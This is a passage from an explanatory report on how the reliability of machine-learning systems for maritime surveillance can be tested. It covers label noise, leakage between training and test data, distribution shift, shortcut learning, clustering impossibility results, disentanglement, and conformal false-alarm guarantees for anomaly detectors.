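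Disagreement of this kind limits what a test can show. If two analysts disagree on 10% of images, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 5%. A flawless classifier would therefore score at most 95% on average when marked against each analyst's labels. A buyer who demands 99% accuracy can't verify it with those labels. If one classifier scores 94% and another 95%, the second may be better at recognising vehicles or only better at predicting what the analysts will write. A majority vote among more analysts removes careless slips but not mistakes that they all make. A better remedy is a label from another source, such as port records for ships or a test range where somebody parked the vehicles and recorded what they were. Such labels are easiest to get for one's own equipment, but the classifier may need to recognise someone else's.

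### The same ships in training and test

The test in the previous section was less informative than it looked because it used bursts of 30 frames of each ship. Splitting a ship's frames between the training and test sets is worse, because the classifier can then recognise the individual ship instead of its type, which makes the score too high.

*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the classification of ships by their underwater sound. It split two public collections of recordings into training and test data, first at random, as other researchers had done, and then so that no ship appeared in both. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8% on one collection and from 88.8% to 41.6% on the other, which consists of one-second clips. The 41.6% is a rough figure because the second collection contains only 93 ships, which leaves about nine for each test. But accuracy also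 fell on a balanced five-class version of the paper's own collection of 4,218 ships, from 82.6% to 66.5% for the network that did best without shared ships.

A data split that makes the test too easy can also mislead engineers about which model to use. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) compared splitting recordings at random with splitting them by date. Two networks scored higher with the random split but did worse on two other collections of underwater sound.

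The right split depends on the traffic. If the station mostly records the same forty ferries and tankers every week, it is fair to test the classifier partly on ships from its training set. For a port with many first-time visitors, most of the ships in the test should be new to the classifier. Hashemi and colleagues found that a greater variety of ships also helps in training. Doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 points of accuracy, while doubling the hours of recording added about one.

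### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Its three forms have different effects on a test score.

The inputs can change while the right answer for each one stays the same. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 test photographs showed ships in haze, and the classifier got 15 of those and 15 of the 2,850 clear ones wrong. Its error rate is then 10% in haze and about 0.5% in clear air, or 1% overall. In winter, when 40% of photographs are hazy, the same classifier gets 4.3% wrong. The engineers can work this out in advance because they counted the hazy photographs separately, but they have to assume that winter haze looks like the haze in the test.

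The guarantee can stop holding when the base rates change. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of patrol boats and wrongly calls 0.5% of other ships patrol boats. When patrol boats are 2% of traffic, about 80% of its "patrol boat" answers are right. If they drop to 0.2%, only 28% are right, although the classifier's error rates for each type of ship haven't changed. A change in the mix of classes can also make a model look worse than it is. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) retested an underground positioning system almost three years later. Its average precision across 95 classes had fallen from 0.656 to 0.187, but 53 of those classes no longer occurred in the data and so counted as zero. Average precision on the remaining 42 was about 0.42, so roughly half of the apparent loss came from counting the missing classes as zero.

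Lastly, the meaning of a label can change. If the station's commander decides in January that armed fishing boats now count as patrol boats, the photographs look the same as in December and the classifier gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) and others suggest monitoring the incoming photographs, which can reveal haze or a dirty lens but not a change in what a label means.

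A new sensor is one of the most common causes of changed inputs, and it can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, prepared a model to detect clouds and floods from satellites. They trained the cloud detector on labelled images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which a pixel covers 10 to 20 metres of ground, and tested it on images from the Australian Kanyini mission, in which a pixel covers 75 metres. Its accuracy at classifying image tiles fell to 39.8%. The paper reports a drop of 48.2%, which would put the original accuracy at about 88% if that figure is in percentage points. Flood detection unexpectedly improved slightly on the Kanyini images, so engineers can't assume that a new sensor will affect every task in the same way.

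Noise has a similar effect on sonar-like tasks. *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026) trained underwater sound detectors on clear, medium or noisy recordings and tested each on all three. On noisy recordings, the detector trained on clear ones had an average precision of 0.094 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.115 for the one trained on noisy ones. Both scores are poor, but a developer who collects only clear recordings loses performance in noise, where detection is hardest.

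### Why no method can promise to cope with new conditions

The station's camera automatically supplies unlabelled photographs of the new conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method that uses such photographs to adapt by itself can have a general guarantee.

For a simple version of the argument, suppose the station buys a thermal camera for use at night, and many ships appear on it as a long blob with one bright spot. Two possible worlds could have the same daytime photographs, daytime labels and thermal images, but these blobs are ferries in one and tankers in the other. An adaptation method receives the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers, and in at least one world they are wrong. Only an assumption that connects thermal images to daytime photographs can rule out one of the worlds, and the data don't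 supply that assumption.

The theorems go further and show that even some plausible assumptions are not enough. Ben David and colleagues considered three:

- The old and new inputs are similar.
- Some classifier of the type being trained does well on both the old and the new data.
- The rule that connects inputs to labels has not changed (the *covariate shift* assumption).

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the others together don't guarantee success. This is a problem because engineers find the third easiest to defend, since a ferry is a ferry in any weather. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training photographs that resemble the new conditions, for instance by counting each hazy one eight times. The paper shows that this reweighting can help a great deal in one task and do great damage in another, even when the two tasks can't be distinguished using the available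 inputs.

If the engineers do make assumptions, they can calculate a limit. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a bound from the work of Ben-David and others. The same reasoning applied to a classifier that is already trained gives:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + change in the labelling rule + distance between old and new inputs.

The distance here is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new shares of any kind of photograph. If haze goes from 5% to 40% of photographs and nothing else changes, the distance is 35 percentage points. The bound then guarantees only that the classifier's error rate, originally 1%, is at most 36%, when the real figure is 4.3%. This is correct but far too loose to be useful, and the engineers can't calculate the change in the labelling rule without new labels. A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*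 by Ben-David and Urner, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Unlabelled data from the new conditions provably helps in some settings.

Classifiers don't always fail in new conditions, but somebody has to state why the new conditions are enough like the old ones and support that claim with evidence other than the test score. The natural place to do this is the operational design domain, where "haze" should come with a description of the haze that the engineers tested.

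### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no primary source for the well-known story of an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks, then discovered it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The paper collects versions going back decades. In some the network learned the weather, and in others the time of day or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about what such a network might have learned.

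For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now get about 99% right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle and its surroundings in every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that the training and test images share the same ground clutter, so a network can use the background to identify the vehicle. A *shortcut* is a feature like this background, which predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with the object.

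This experiment shows that a network could use the shortcut, but it doesn't show that a network which sees the whole image does so. To test this, Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a larger set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and tested them on three cluttered scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on new images of the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
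|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

On new scenes the network did better without the background, so the background was misleading it. But removing the background recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. The "vehicle only" images still included some ground around the vehicle, which may account for part of the remaining loss, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to the background shortcut. An ordinary held-out test, with images from the training scenes, would have produced a score of 96.8% and would not have revealed the drop or the network's reliance on the background.

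Shortcuts arise when the training data favour the wrong cue, and every network trained on those data tends to fail in the same way. A different problem, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call *underspecification*, arises when the data don't determine which cue a model uses. Many different models then do equally well on the held-out test, and the training procedure produces one of them more or less arbitrarily.

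D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the same network on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the parameters' random starting values and other chance elements of training. On the standard test they scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

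The same thing happened with a medical system meant for real use. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more from each other on this camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, but the difference in spread was larger than chance would easily explain.

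This means the station can't treat two classifiers with the same 1% error rate as interchangeable. If the engineers retrain the classifier with a new seed and get the same test score, they still have to test it in haze to find out whether it works as well there as the old one did. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such *stress tests* for every behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover.

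### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described how an experimental target recognition program failed in conditions outside its training. According to his account in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

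The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test which change caused the failure. Defense One doesn't report the number of images or an exact score for the first condition. "Confident 90 percent of the time" could mean an average stated probability of 0.9 or a high probability in nine cases out of ten. Because the account is a general's spoken summary, it is good evidence that a serious failure occurred but weak evidence of its exact size.

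Shaya's radar experiments make the account plausible because they changed only the angle. With the same amount of training data each time, accuracy on the 40 civilian vehicles averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Older results look better, but they come from telling only three military vehicles apart. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), found that published methods trained at an angle of 17 degrees averaged 98% when tested at 30 degrees and 76% when tested at 45.

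Shaya found that when most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, those few did worse than when no type had such images. At a gap of 45 degrees, they scored 9.0% instead of 22.4%. The network mostly assigned them to the types it knew from that angle. An army would be in much the same position if it had pictures of its own vehicles from all sides but of an opponent's from only a few.

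The program's 90% confidence matters as much as its 25% accuracy, because an operator who had told it to report only confident detections would still have received mostly wrong ones. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's probabilities fall when the input is unfamiliar. Conformal prediction would not have helped either, because images from the second sensor were not exchangeable with those from the first.

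### Measuring the loss with new labels

Simpson could give the 25% figure only because someone knew where the missiles were. The theorems of Ben-David and colleagues apply to methods that have no labelled examples from the new conditions. Once people have labelled some examples from those conditions, engineers can count errors again.

Engineers need few labels to detect a large drop in accuracy. A program that is 90% accurate has about a one in a hundred billion chance of getting five or fewer of 20 random images right. To check the effect of the haze, the station could label 300 photographs taken in winter. If the classifier gets 13 wrong, the engineers can drop the 1.4% limit and set a new winter limit of just under 7%, because a classifier that met the old limit would make 13 or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 such samples. Detecting a small drop takes more labels. The engineers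 need about 900 labelled photographs to have a four in five chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

The photographs have to be a random sample of the new traffic. Labelling only the pictures that look odd will exaggerate the loss, and labelling only the clear ones will hide it. Retraining on the labels can also repair the model. When Du and colleagues retrained the last part of their cloud detector on labelled images from the Kanyini mission, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 97.2%, and it performed strongly even with a quarter of those labels.

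## Is there a right answer to test an unsupervised system against?

Du and colleagues could measure how badly their cloud detector did on a new satellite because each tile of an image either shows cloud or doesn't. But the station's engineers might want a program to sort a month of vessel tracks into groups. It could sort them by route, speed or time of day, and all three groupings are sound. The night ferry belongs with the day ferry by route, with the container ships by speed, and with the boats that go out before dawn by time of day. A customs officer, a harbour pilot and a fisheries inspector might each want a different grouping, and the AIS records don't show which of them will use it.

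The engineers make the choice, sometimes without noticing, when they define the distance between two tracks. Measuring the kilometres between paths groups the tracks by route, while measuring the difference in knots groups them by speed. The choice also affects any anomaly detector that, like Hage and colleagues', flags tracks outside every group. A ferry that makes its usual crossing at 3 a.m. fits its route group but may not fit any group based on time of day.

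### Kleinberg's theorem

Fixing the distances does not settle which groups are right. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any method that takes the distances between all pairs of items and returns groups. He listed three properties that such a method might be expected to have:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups. Switching from kilometres to nautical miles should make no difference.
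- *Richness*: for every possible grouping of the items, there are some distances that lead the method to return it. The method has no built-in limit on the number or size of groups.
- *Consistency*: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method has all three. To see why, suppose that one does. By richness, there are some "scattered" distances, say between 4 and 10 kilometres, for which it puts every vessel in a group of its own. There are also some "bunched" distances, say between 1 and 3 kilometres, for which it puts all the vessels in one group. Multiplying the bunched distances by ten gives distances between 10 and 30 kilometres, and by scale invariance the method must still return one group. But each distance is now at least as large as the scattered distance between the same two vessels. The scattered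 vessels could have reached these positions just by moving further apart, so by consistency the method must put each one in a group of its own, which contradicts the single group that scale invariance requires.

A longer argument shows that the contradiction arises between any grouping and a version of it in which some groups are split further, not just in these extreme cases.

Methods can have any two of the properties. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that Kleinberg showed this with three versions of one method, *single linkage*. Single linkage starts with each vessel in its own group and repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest. The stopping rule determines which property each version lacks.

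| Single linkage stops when | Missing property | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| five groups remain | Richness | It can never return four groups or six |
| the closest groups are more than 2 km apart | Scale invariance | Doubling every distance can leave more groups |
| the closest groups are further apart than a tenth of the largest distance in the data | Consistency | Moving one group far out to sea raises the limit, which can merge two others |

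### Replies to the theorem

In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David replied that the problem lies in how Kleinberg stated consistency. They drew six groups and then moved the points in ways that consistency allows, until three groups described the data better than six. A sensible method would switch to three, but consistency forbids it. They therefore proposed requirements for a *quality measure*, which scores any grouping, instead of for the method that produces the groups. Consistency then means only that moving the points in these ways never worsens the original grouping's score, though another grouping's score may improve more. The three properties are then compatible, and several natural measures have all of them.

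Zadeh and Ben-David (2012), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, changed richness instead. The user states the number of groups, and the method only has to be able to return every grouping with that number. This removes the contradiction, because a grouping and a finer version of it never have the same number of groups. Single linkage then has all three properties, but so does a method that minimises the total distance between members of the same group, and the two can return different groups. To make single linkage the only method that qualifies, they had to add further requirements, chiefly that the groups depend only on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of links that connects every item. They don't expect every clustering method to meet this requirement. It suits data such as folk tales copied many times, where two very different versions may belong together because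 a chain of small changes connects them.

Most recently, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that methods which return a hierarchy of groups within groups can satisfy close equivalents of Kleinberg's properties. Infinitely many methods do, and many of these are incompatible with each other, but any finite collection of them agrees on the groups that are sufficiently well separated.

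So the contradiction can be avoided, but none of these replies produces a single right answer. The theorem doesn't show that clustering is useless. If the station's traffic consists of two dense clumps 50 kilometres apart, almost any method will find them. The choice of distance, made before the method starts, is what makes routes, speeds and times of day all valid groupings, not the theorem. An assessor should therefore ask what choices the developers made. A claim that a program finds the five main routes is specific enough to test, unlike a claim that it finds the "natural" groups in the traffic.

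### Scores that need no labels

Developers who have no right answers to test against often use an *internal quality score*, such as the popular *silhouette*, which they calculate from the data and the groups alone. For each vessel, a is its average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The vessel's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette is the average score over all vessels. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is supposed to be better.

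Suppose two parallel shipping lanes run 2 kilometres apart, each with ten ships at intervals of 1 kilometre. Grouping the ships by lane gives a silhouette of 0.11. Grouping them into a western half and an eastern half, each containing ships from both lanes, gives 0.50. The second grouping means nothing to a sailor, but its silhouette is higher because the measure favours compact groups and shipping lanes are long and thin.

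Ackerman and Ben-David's *weakest link* measure gives the opposite result. It divides the longest step needed to travel from ship to ship within a group by the shortest distance between groups, so lower is better. The lanes score 1/2 and the halves score 2/1. Chains such as lanes do well on this measure, but a single point can change the score sharply. One fishing boat anchored halfway between two opposite ships doubles the lanes' score to 1, although the traffic has hardly changed.

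*Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) notes that the Caliński–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices, like the silhouette, tend to favour *convex* groups, which have no bends or hollows. A lane that curves round a headland is not convex. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that groups of very different sizes can distort such scores. This matters for a station whose most interesting group may have only a few members.

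In *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) tested 52 internal scores on many data sets for which experts had supplied reference groupings. For each score, they searched for the grouping that maximised it and compared the result with the experts' groupings. Many scores favoured groupings that matched expert knowledge poorly, and some of the highest-scoring groupings looked almost random. One data set had six different reference groupings, all of which the researchers accepted as valid. The experiment shows why internal scores can't replace labels, because the researchers needed the experts' groupings to find out which scores to trust.

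High scores can also be circular. *K-means*, one of the most common clustering methods, chooses k centres to minimise the average squared distance between each record and its nearest centre. Gagolewski and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of groups, this amounts to maximising the Caliński–Harabasz index. A supplier who groups tracks with k-means and then reports a high value of this index has shown only that the program did well on the objective it was designed to optimise.

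### Groups that come out the same every time

Another substitute for a right answer is *stability*. The engineers draw two random samples of tracks, group each one, and measure how often the results disagree about whether two tracks belong together. Groups that hardly change from sample to sample are stable, but this does not prove that they are real. Developers often use stability to choose the number of groups.

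In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed that groups can be stable without being meaningful. They proved that, for a broad class of methods that includes k-means, the groups become stable as the sample grows whenever a single grouping minimises the cost function. For example, vessel speeds spread evenly from 0 to 20 knots contain no groups, but k-means with four groups will always divide them at about 5, 10 and 15 knots. It is just as stable with three groups or seven.

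Another of their examples is more troubling because it has a clear right answer. Suppose that half of the vessels travel at 0 to 4 knots and the other half at 12 to 16, and that the engineers mistakenly set k-means to find three groups. Splitting the slow vessels in two and splitting the fast ones are equally good, so the result varies from sample to sample and the stability check correctly detects a problem. If 51% of the vessels are fast, however, splitting the fast ones is slightly better, and with enough data k-means will do it every time. Three is still the wrong number of groups, but the check no longer detects the problem because the traffic isn't perfectly symmetrical.

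Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, the stability measured on a finite sample can't be guaranteed to be close to the true stability. The stability check is still worth running, because an operator shouldn't rely on groups that will change when the engineers retrain the program. Passing it shows only that the program gives repeatable results.

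von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering method without knowing why the user wants groups and what will happen to them afterwards. They think it more fruitful to classify the uses of clustering, and to develop tests for each, than to search for the best method for all purposes. At the station, the engineers might use the groups to set a separate alarm threshold for each kind of traffic. They can then compare the false alarms with and without the groups. If they want the groups to help plan patrols, they can check whether patrols meet more of the vessels they were looking for. This approach works less well for an analyst who is exploring the data without knowing what might turn up, because there is no agreed measure of success in advance.

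### Recovering hidden factors

Dimension reduction has a similar problem. The station's autoencoder compresses each track into a few numbers, and an operator could judge an alarm more easily if one number represented speed and another represented distance from shore. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each number corresponds to one real factor. Many hoped that programs could learn such representations from unlabelled data.

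Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data. A simple case shows why. Let s be a vessel's speed and r its distance from shore, each measured as a deviation from the average, and suppose that they vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Define two new numbers:

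u = (s + r)/√2 and v = (s − r)/√2.

u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A model that builds tracks from u and v can therefore produce the same tracks, equally often, as one that builds them from s and r. But a change in speed alone changes both u and v, so neither represents speed. Unlabelled tracks cannot show which model is right, however many there are. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with smooth distributions, not only bell curves, and shows that there are always infinitely many ways to scramble them.

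Real data might have enough structure for programs to find the right factors anyway, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. Some models separated the factors well, but the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

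The researchers also could not identify the good models without labels, because reconstruction error and other unsupervised scores were unreliable. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set, compared with about 50% by chance. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers also varied with the random seed, but a labelled stress test revealed the difference. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found that even scores that use the true factors sometimes differ on what counts as disentangled.

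Extra information can make it possible to recover the true factors. Suppose the engineers know each vessel's type, and that among fishing boats s and r are still independent but have variances of 4 and 1. For these boats, u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5. They are no longer independent, so the engineers can reject them as candidates for the true factors. General proofs for more complicated models need several such groups and further conditions on how the factors vary.

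The order of records in time can play the same role as vessel type, and Locatello and colleagues considered it especially promising because proofs of recovery already existed. They also suggested using records known to share a factor, such as two tracks of the same ship. Earlier theory shows that the hidden factors can be recovered without extra information if the data are weighted sums of those factors and no more than one factor follows a bell curve. Each of these approaches relies on an assumption about the traffic that someone has to justify, because the unlabelled tracks alone can't confirm it.

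### What can be guaranteed without labels

Some guarantees need no labels. Ben-David and colleagues cite a proof that k-means *converges* on data within a bounded range. With enough tracks, its *quantisation error* on new tracks will almost certainly be within any chosen margin of the lowest that k centres could achieve. This error is the average squared distance between a track and the centre that represents it. The proof assumes that the program finds the best centres for its sample, which is computationally hard, so practical versions usually find only approximate ones.

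The engineers can also put an upper bound on the autoencoder's average reconstruction error on new tracks. If they cap each track's error at 1 and the average over 3,000 held-out tracks is 0.040, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.040 + 0.022, or 0.062, at 95% confidence. This bound is useful if the station wants to compress its records to save storage, because reconstruction error is then what matters, but it doesn't limit the number of smugglers missed.

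Guarantees about error are less useful for clustering than for classification. Two classifiers that both get 1% of photographs wrong are equally good by that measure, and the station may not care how they differ internally. But two groupings with the same quantisation error can put the vessels in quite different groups, and the groups are what the user wants. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* (2005), von Luxburg and Ben-David argued that generalisation bounds of the kind used for classification are unsuitable for clustering in general. They suggested convergence proofs and stability as the main replacements, but the 2006 results on stability weakened the case for it.

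### Labels for training and labels for testing

Suppose the fisheries inspector asks which vessels are fishing. An unsupervised program has sorted the tracks into eight groups by shape. The engineers look at a few dozen tracks from each group, decide that groups 3 and 7 are fishing, and freeze the program and this rule. They then draw 3,000 new tracks at random and find out from logbooks, inspections and patrol aircraft whether each vessel was fishing. The rule is wrong for 30 of the 3,000 tracks.

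The supervised ship classifier also made 30 errors on 3,000 examples, so the engineers can claim the same limit for this rule, an error rate of at most 1.4%. The calculation doesn't depend on how they trained the model. The same precautions apply, so they can't test the rule on the tracks they used to name the groups.

Supervised training doesn't provide a guarantee by itself either. If the station lends its ship classifier to a foreign port where nobody labels any photographs, the port has a supervised model but can't establish a limit on its error rate there. Establishing that limit requires correct answers to test the model against. People easily confuse this requirement with the training method because a project that pays for training labels can set some aside for testing, while a project that trains without labels often has none.

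A program trained on labelled fishing tracks will still often make fewer errors than one that happens to group them together. But testing can require far fewer labels than training. If the rule for fishing vessels makes no errors on 300 random tracks, the engineers can claim an error rate below 1%. Labelling 300 tracks may well be feasible for a station that can't label a year of records.

The remaining difficulty is getting the answers. An inspector can find out whether a vessel was fishing, but often can't tell whether it was smuggling without searching it. If one vessel in a thousand is smuggling, searching 3,000 vessels at random would find about three smugglers, far too few to measure the detection rate precisely.

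## What can an anomaly detector promise?

The station has almost no tracks from confirmed smugglers, so its engineers have few examples of what the track anomaly detector should find. They can still use ordinary tracks alone to limit its false alarm rate about as reliably as they limited the ship classifier's error rate, but they can't limit the share of smugglers it misses in the same way.

### How detectors score a track

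The station's autoencoder scores a track by how badly it reconstructs the track, and Gocer and colleagues' isolation forest scores a track by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Three other methods are common. A *nearest-neighbour* detector treats each track as a point, with coordinates such as average speed and distance from shore, and measures how far a new point lies from, say, the tenth-closest point in the records. Using the tenth-closest point instead of the closest prevents one odd track in the records from making a similar new track look normal. A *density model* fits a probability distribution to the records and flags tracks where the probability density is low. A *one-class* method draws a tight boundary around most of the recorded tracks, perhaps 99%, and flags any track that falls outside it.

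All five methods assume that threats are rare in the records and differ from ordinary traffic in the quantities the engineers measure. If a gang has made the same run every week, a year of records contains 52 near-copies of it, so the next run has many close neighbours and the autoencoder has learned to rebuild it. If contraband travels in a lorry on the scheduled ferry, the ship's track is ordinary, and no method that uses only tracks can find the contraband.

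### Limiting false alarms without a single threat

Suppose the engineers set aside 999 ordinary tracks that played no part in training. This is their calibration set. They run the detector on each one and keep the scores. When a new vessel passes, they count how many calibration tracks score at least as high and compute a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of calibration tracks that score at least as high) / (999 + 1).

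If four calibration tracks score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The station raises an alarm whenever p is 1% or less, meaning that at most nine calibration tracks score at least that high.

As in conformal prediction, exchangeability makes a new ordinary vessel equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Ten of those places trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1%, or lower if scores tie. This argument works for any scoring method and makes no assumptions about threats. A program that gave every track a random score would have the same false alarm guarantee, but it would catch only 1% of smugglers.

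The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this average may not satisfy somebody who has only one set. With 999 calibration tracks, about one station in twenty will draw a set that gives it a false alarm rate above 1.6%, and it will keep that rate until it recalibrates. If the engineers raise alarms only for tracks that score above the fifth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth-highest, they can be 95% confident that their own rate is below 1%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for every threshold at once, though using them sometimes means catching fewer outliers.

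Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different vessels dependent on each other. This matters if an analyst combines a day's p-values to test whether anything unusual happened, because Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that if each day brought three times as many tracks as the calibration set holds, a test designed to give a false alarm on 5% of harmless days would do so on 20.5% of them. Correcting the test's threshold fixes this problem.

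Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. If the engineers calibrate in February, the yachts that arrive in June are not exchangeable with the calibration tracks, and many will trigger alarms. The engineers can detect this without labelling any tracks. Nearly all vessels are ordinary, so the share of traffic that the detector flags is nearly the same as its false alarm rate. If that share rises from 1% to 3%, the traffic has probably changed, and the engineers can recalibrate on recent tracks. They would need new labels to run a similar check on the ship classifier.

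### Threats hidden among the ordinary tracks

The calibration tracks also have to be ordinary, but nobody has searched those 999 vessels, and some may be smugglers. Smugglers with high scores take the top places in the ranking, so a new track needs a higher score to trigger an alarm. This usually pushes the false alarm rate below its target and makes the detector miss more threats.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that the false alarm rate stays within its target as long as the outliers hidden in the calibration data tend to score higher than ordinary items. If they tend to score lower, the rate can exceed the target. In the paper's tests on six image data sets, with a 1% target and outliers making up 5% of the calibration data, the false alarm rate averaged 0.4%. The same detector caught almost twice as many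 outliers when the calibration data was clean.

One remedy is to have people check the 50 highest-scoring calibration items and remove only the confirmed outliers. In the experiment, this kept the false alarm rate at 0.8% and caught about 1.8 times as many outliers as the uncleaned set. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% without checking them raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, because it also removed ordinary items that happened to look odd. Using the same 50 checks on a random sample, to build a small clean calibration set, caught no outliers, because the smallest p-value that 50 items can produce is 1/51, or about 2%, which can't meet a 1% target.

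### Why the detection rate has no such limit

No similar calculation gives a detection rate. Suppose the detector flags exactly 1% of ordinary traffic. If smugglers sail just as other vessels do, it will catch 1% of them. If they keep to the middle of the shipping lane at average speed, it may catch none. If they speed across a fish farm at night, it may catch them all. The year of records and the calibration set could be the same in all three cases.

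Even a good model of ordinary traffic may not make foreign traffic look improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with images by training a model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then giving it pictures of house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per pixel value, where a lower figure means a more likely picture. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per picture, and each bit fewer doubles the likelihood. A detector that flagged unlikely pictures would have flagged the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

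The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of image model. But a model trained on house numbers gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the effect, for a simplified version of Glow, largely to pixel values varying less in the house numbers. Something similar could well happen with vessel tracks. A boat that holds its course and speed on autopilot for hours is easier to predict than a ferry that keeps turning to avoid yachts, so a model trained on ferry traffic might give the boat's track a very high likelihood.

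Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the difficulty remains even if the model is exactly right, although better models might have done better than those imperfect ones. Their argument rests on the definition of density as the share of the data per unit of measurement. Suppose 4% of vessels travel at 4 to 5 knots and 2% at 15 to 16 knots. Per knot, the fast vessels are rarer. The same vessels can also be described by the minutes they take to cover a nautical mile. The slow ones take between 12 and 15 minutes, so their 4% is spread over three minutes, or 1.3% per minute. The fast ones take between 3.75 and 4 minutes, so their 2% is spread over a quarter of a minute, or 8% per minute. The slow vessels are now rarer, even though both descriptions contain the same information and both densities are correct.

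Le Lan and Dinh proved that some reversible change in how the data are described can give every point almost any density. Such a change can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier even while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also made an image in which nearly all pixels are black, about one in a thousand is white and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People see the white pixels as the odd ones, but a detector with perfect knowledge of the distribution flags only the grey ones. The white pixels are almost exactly the same colour as one another, so their density is as high as that of the black pixels.

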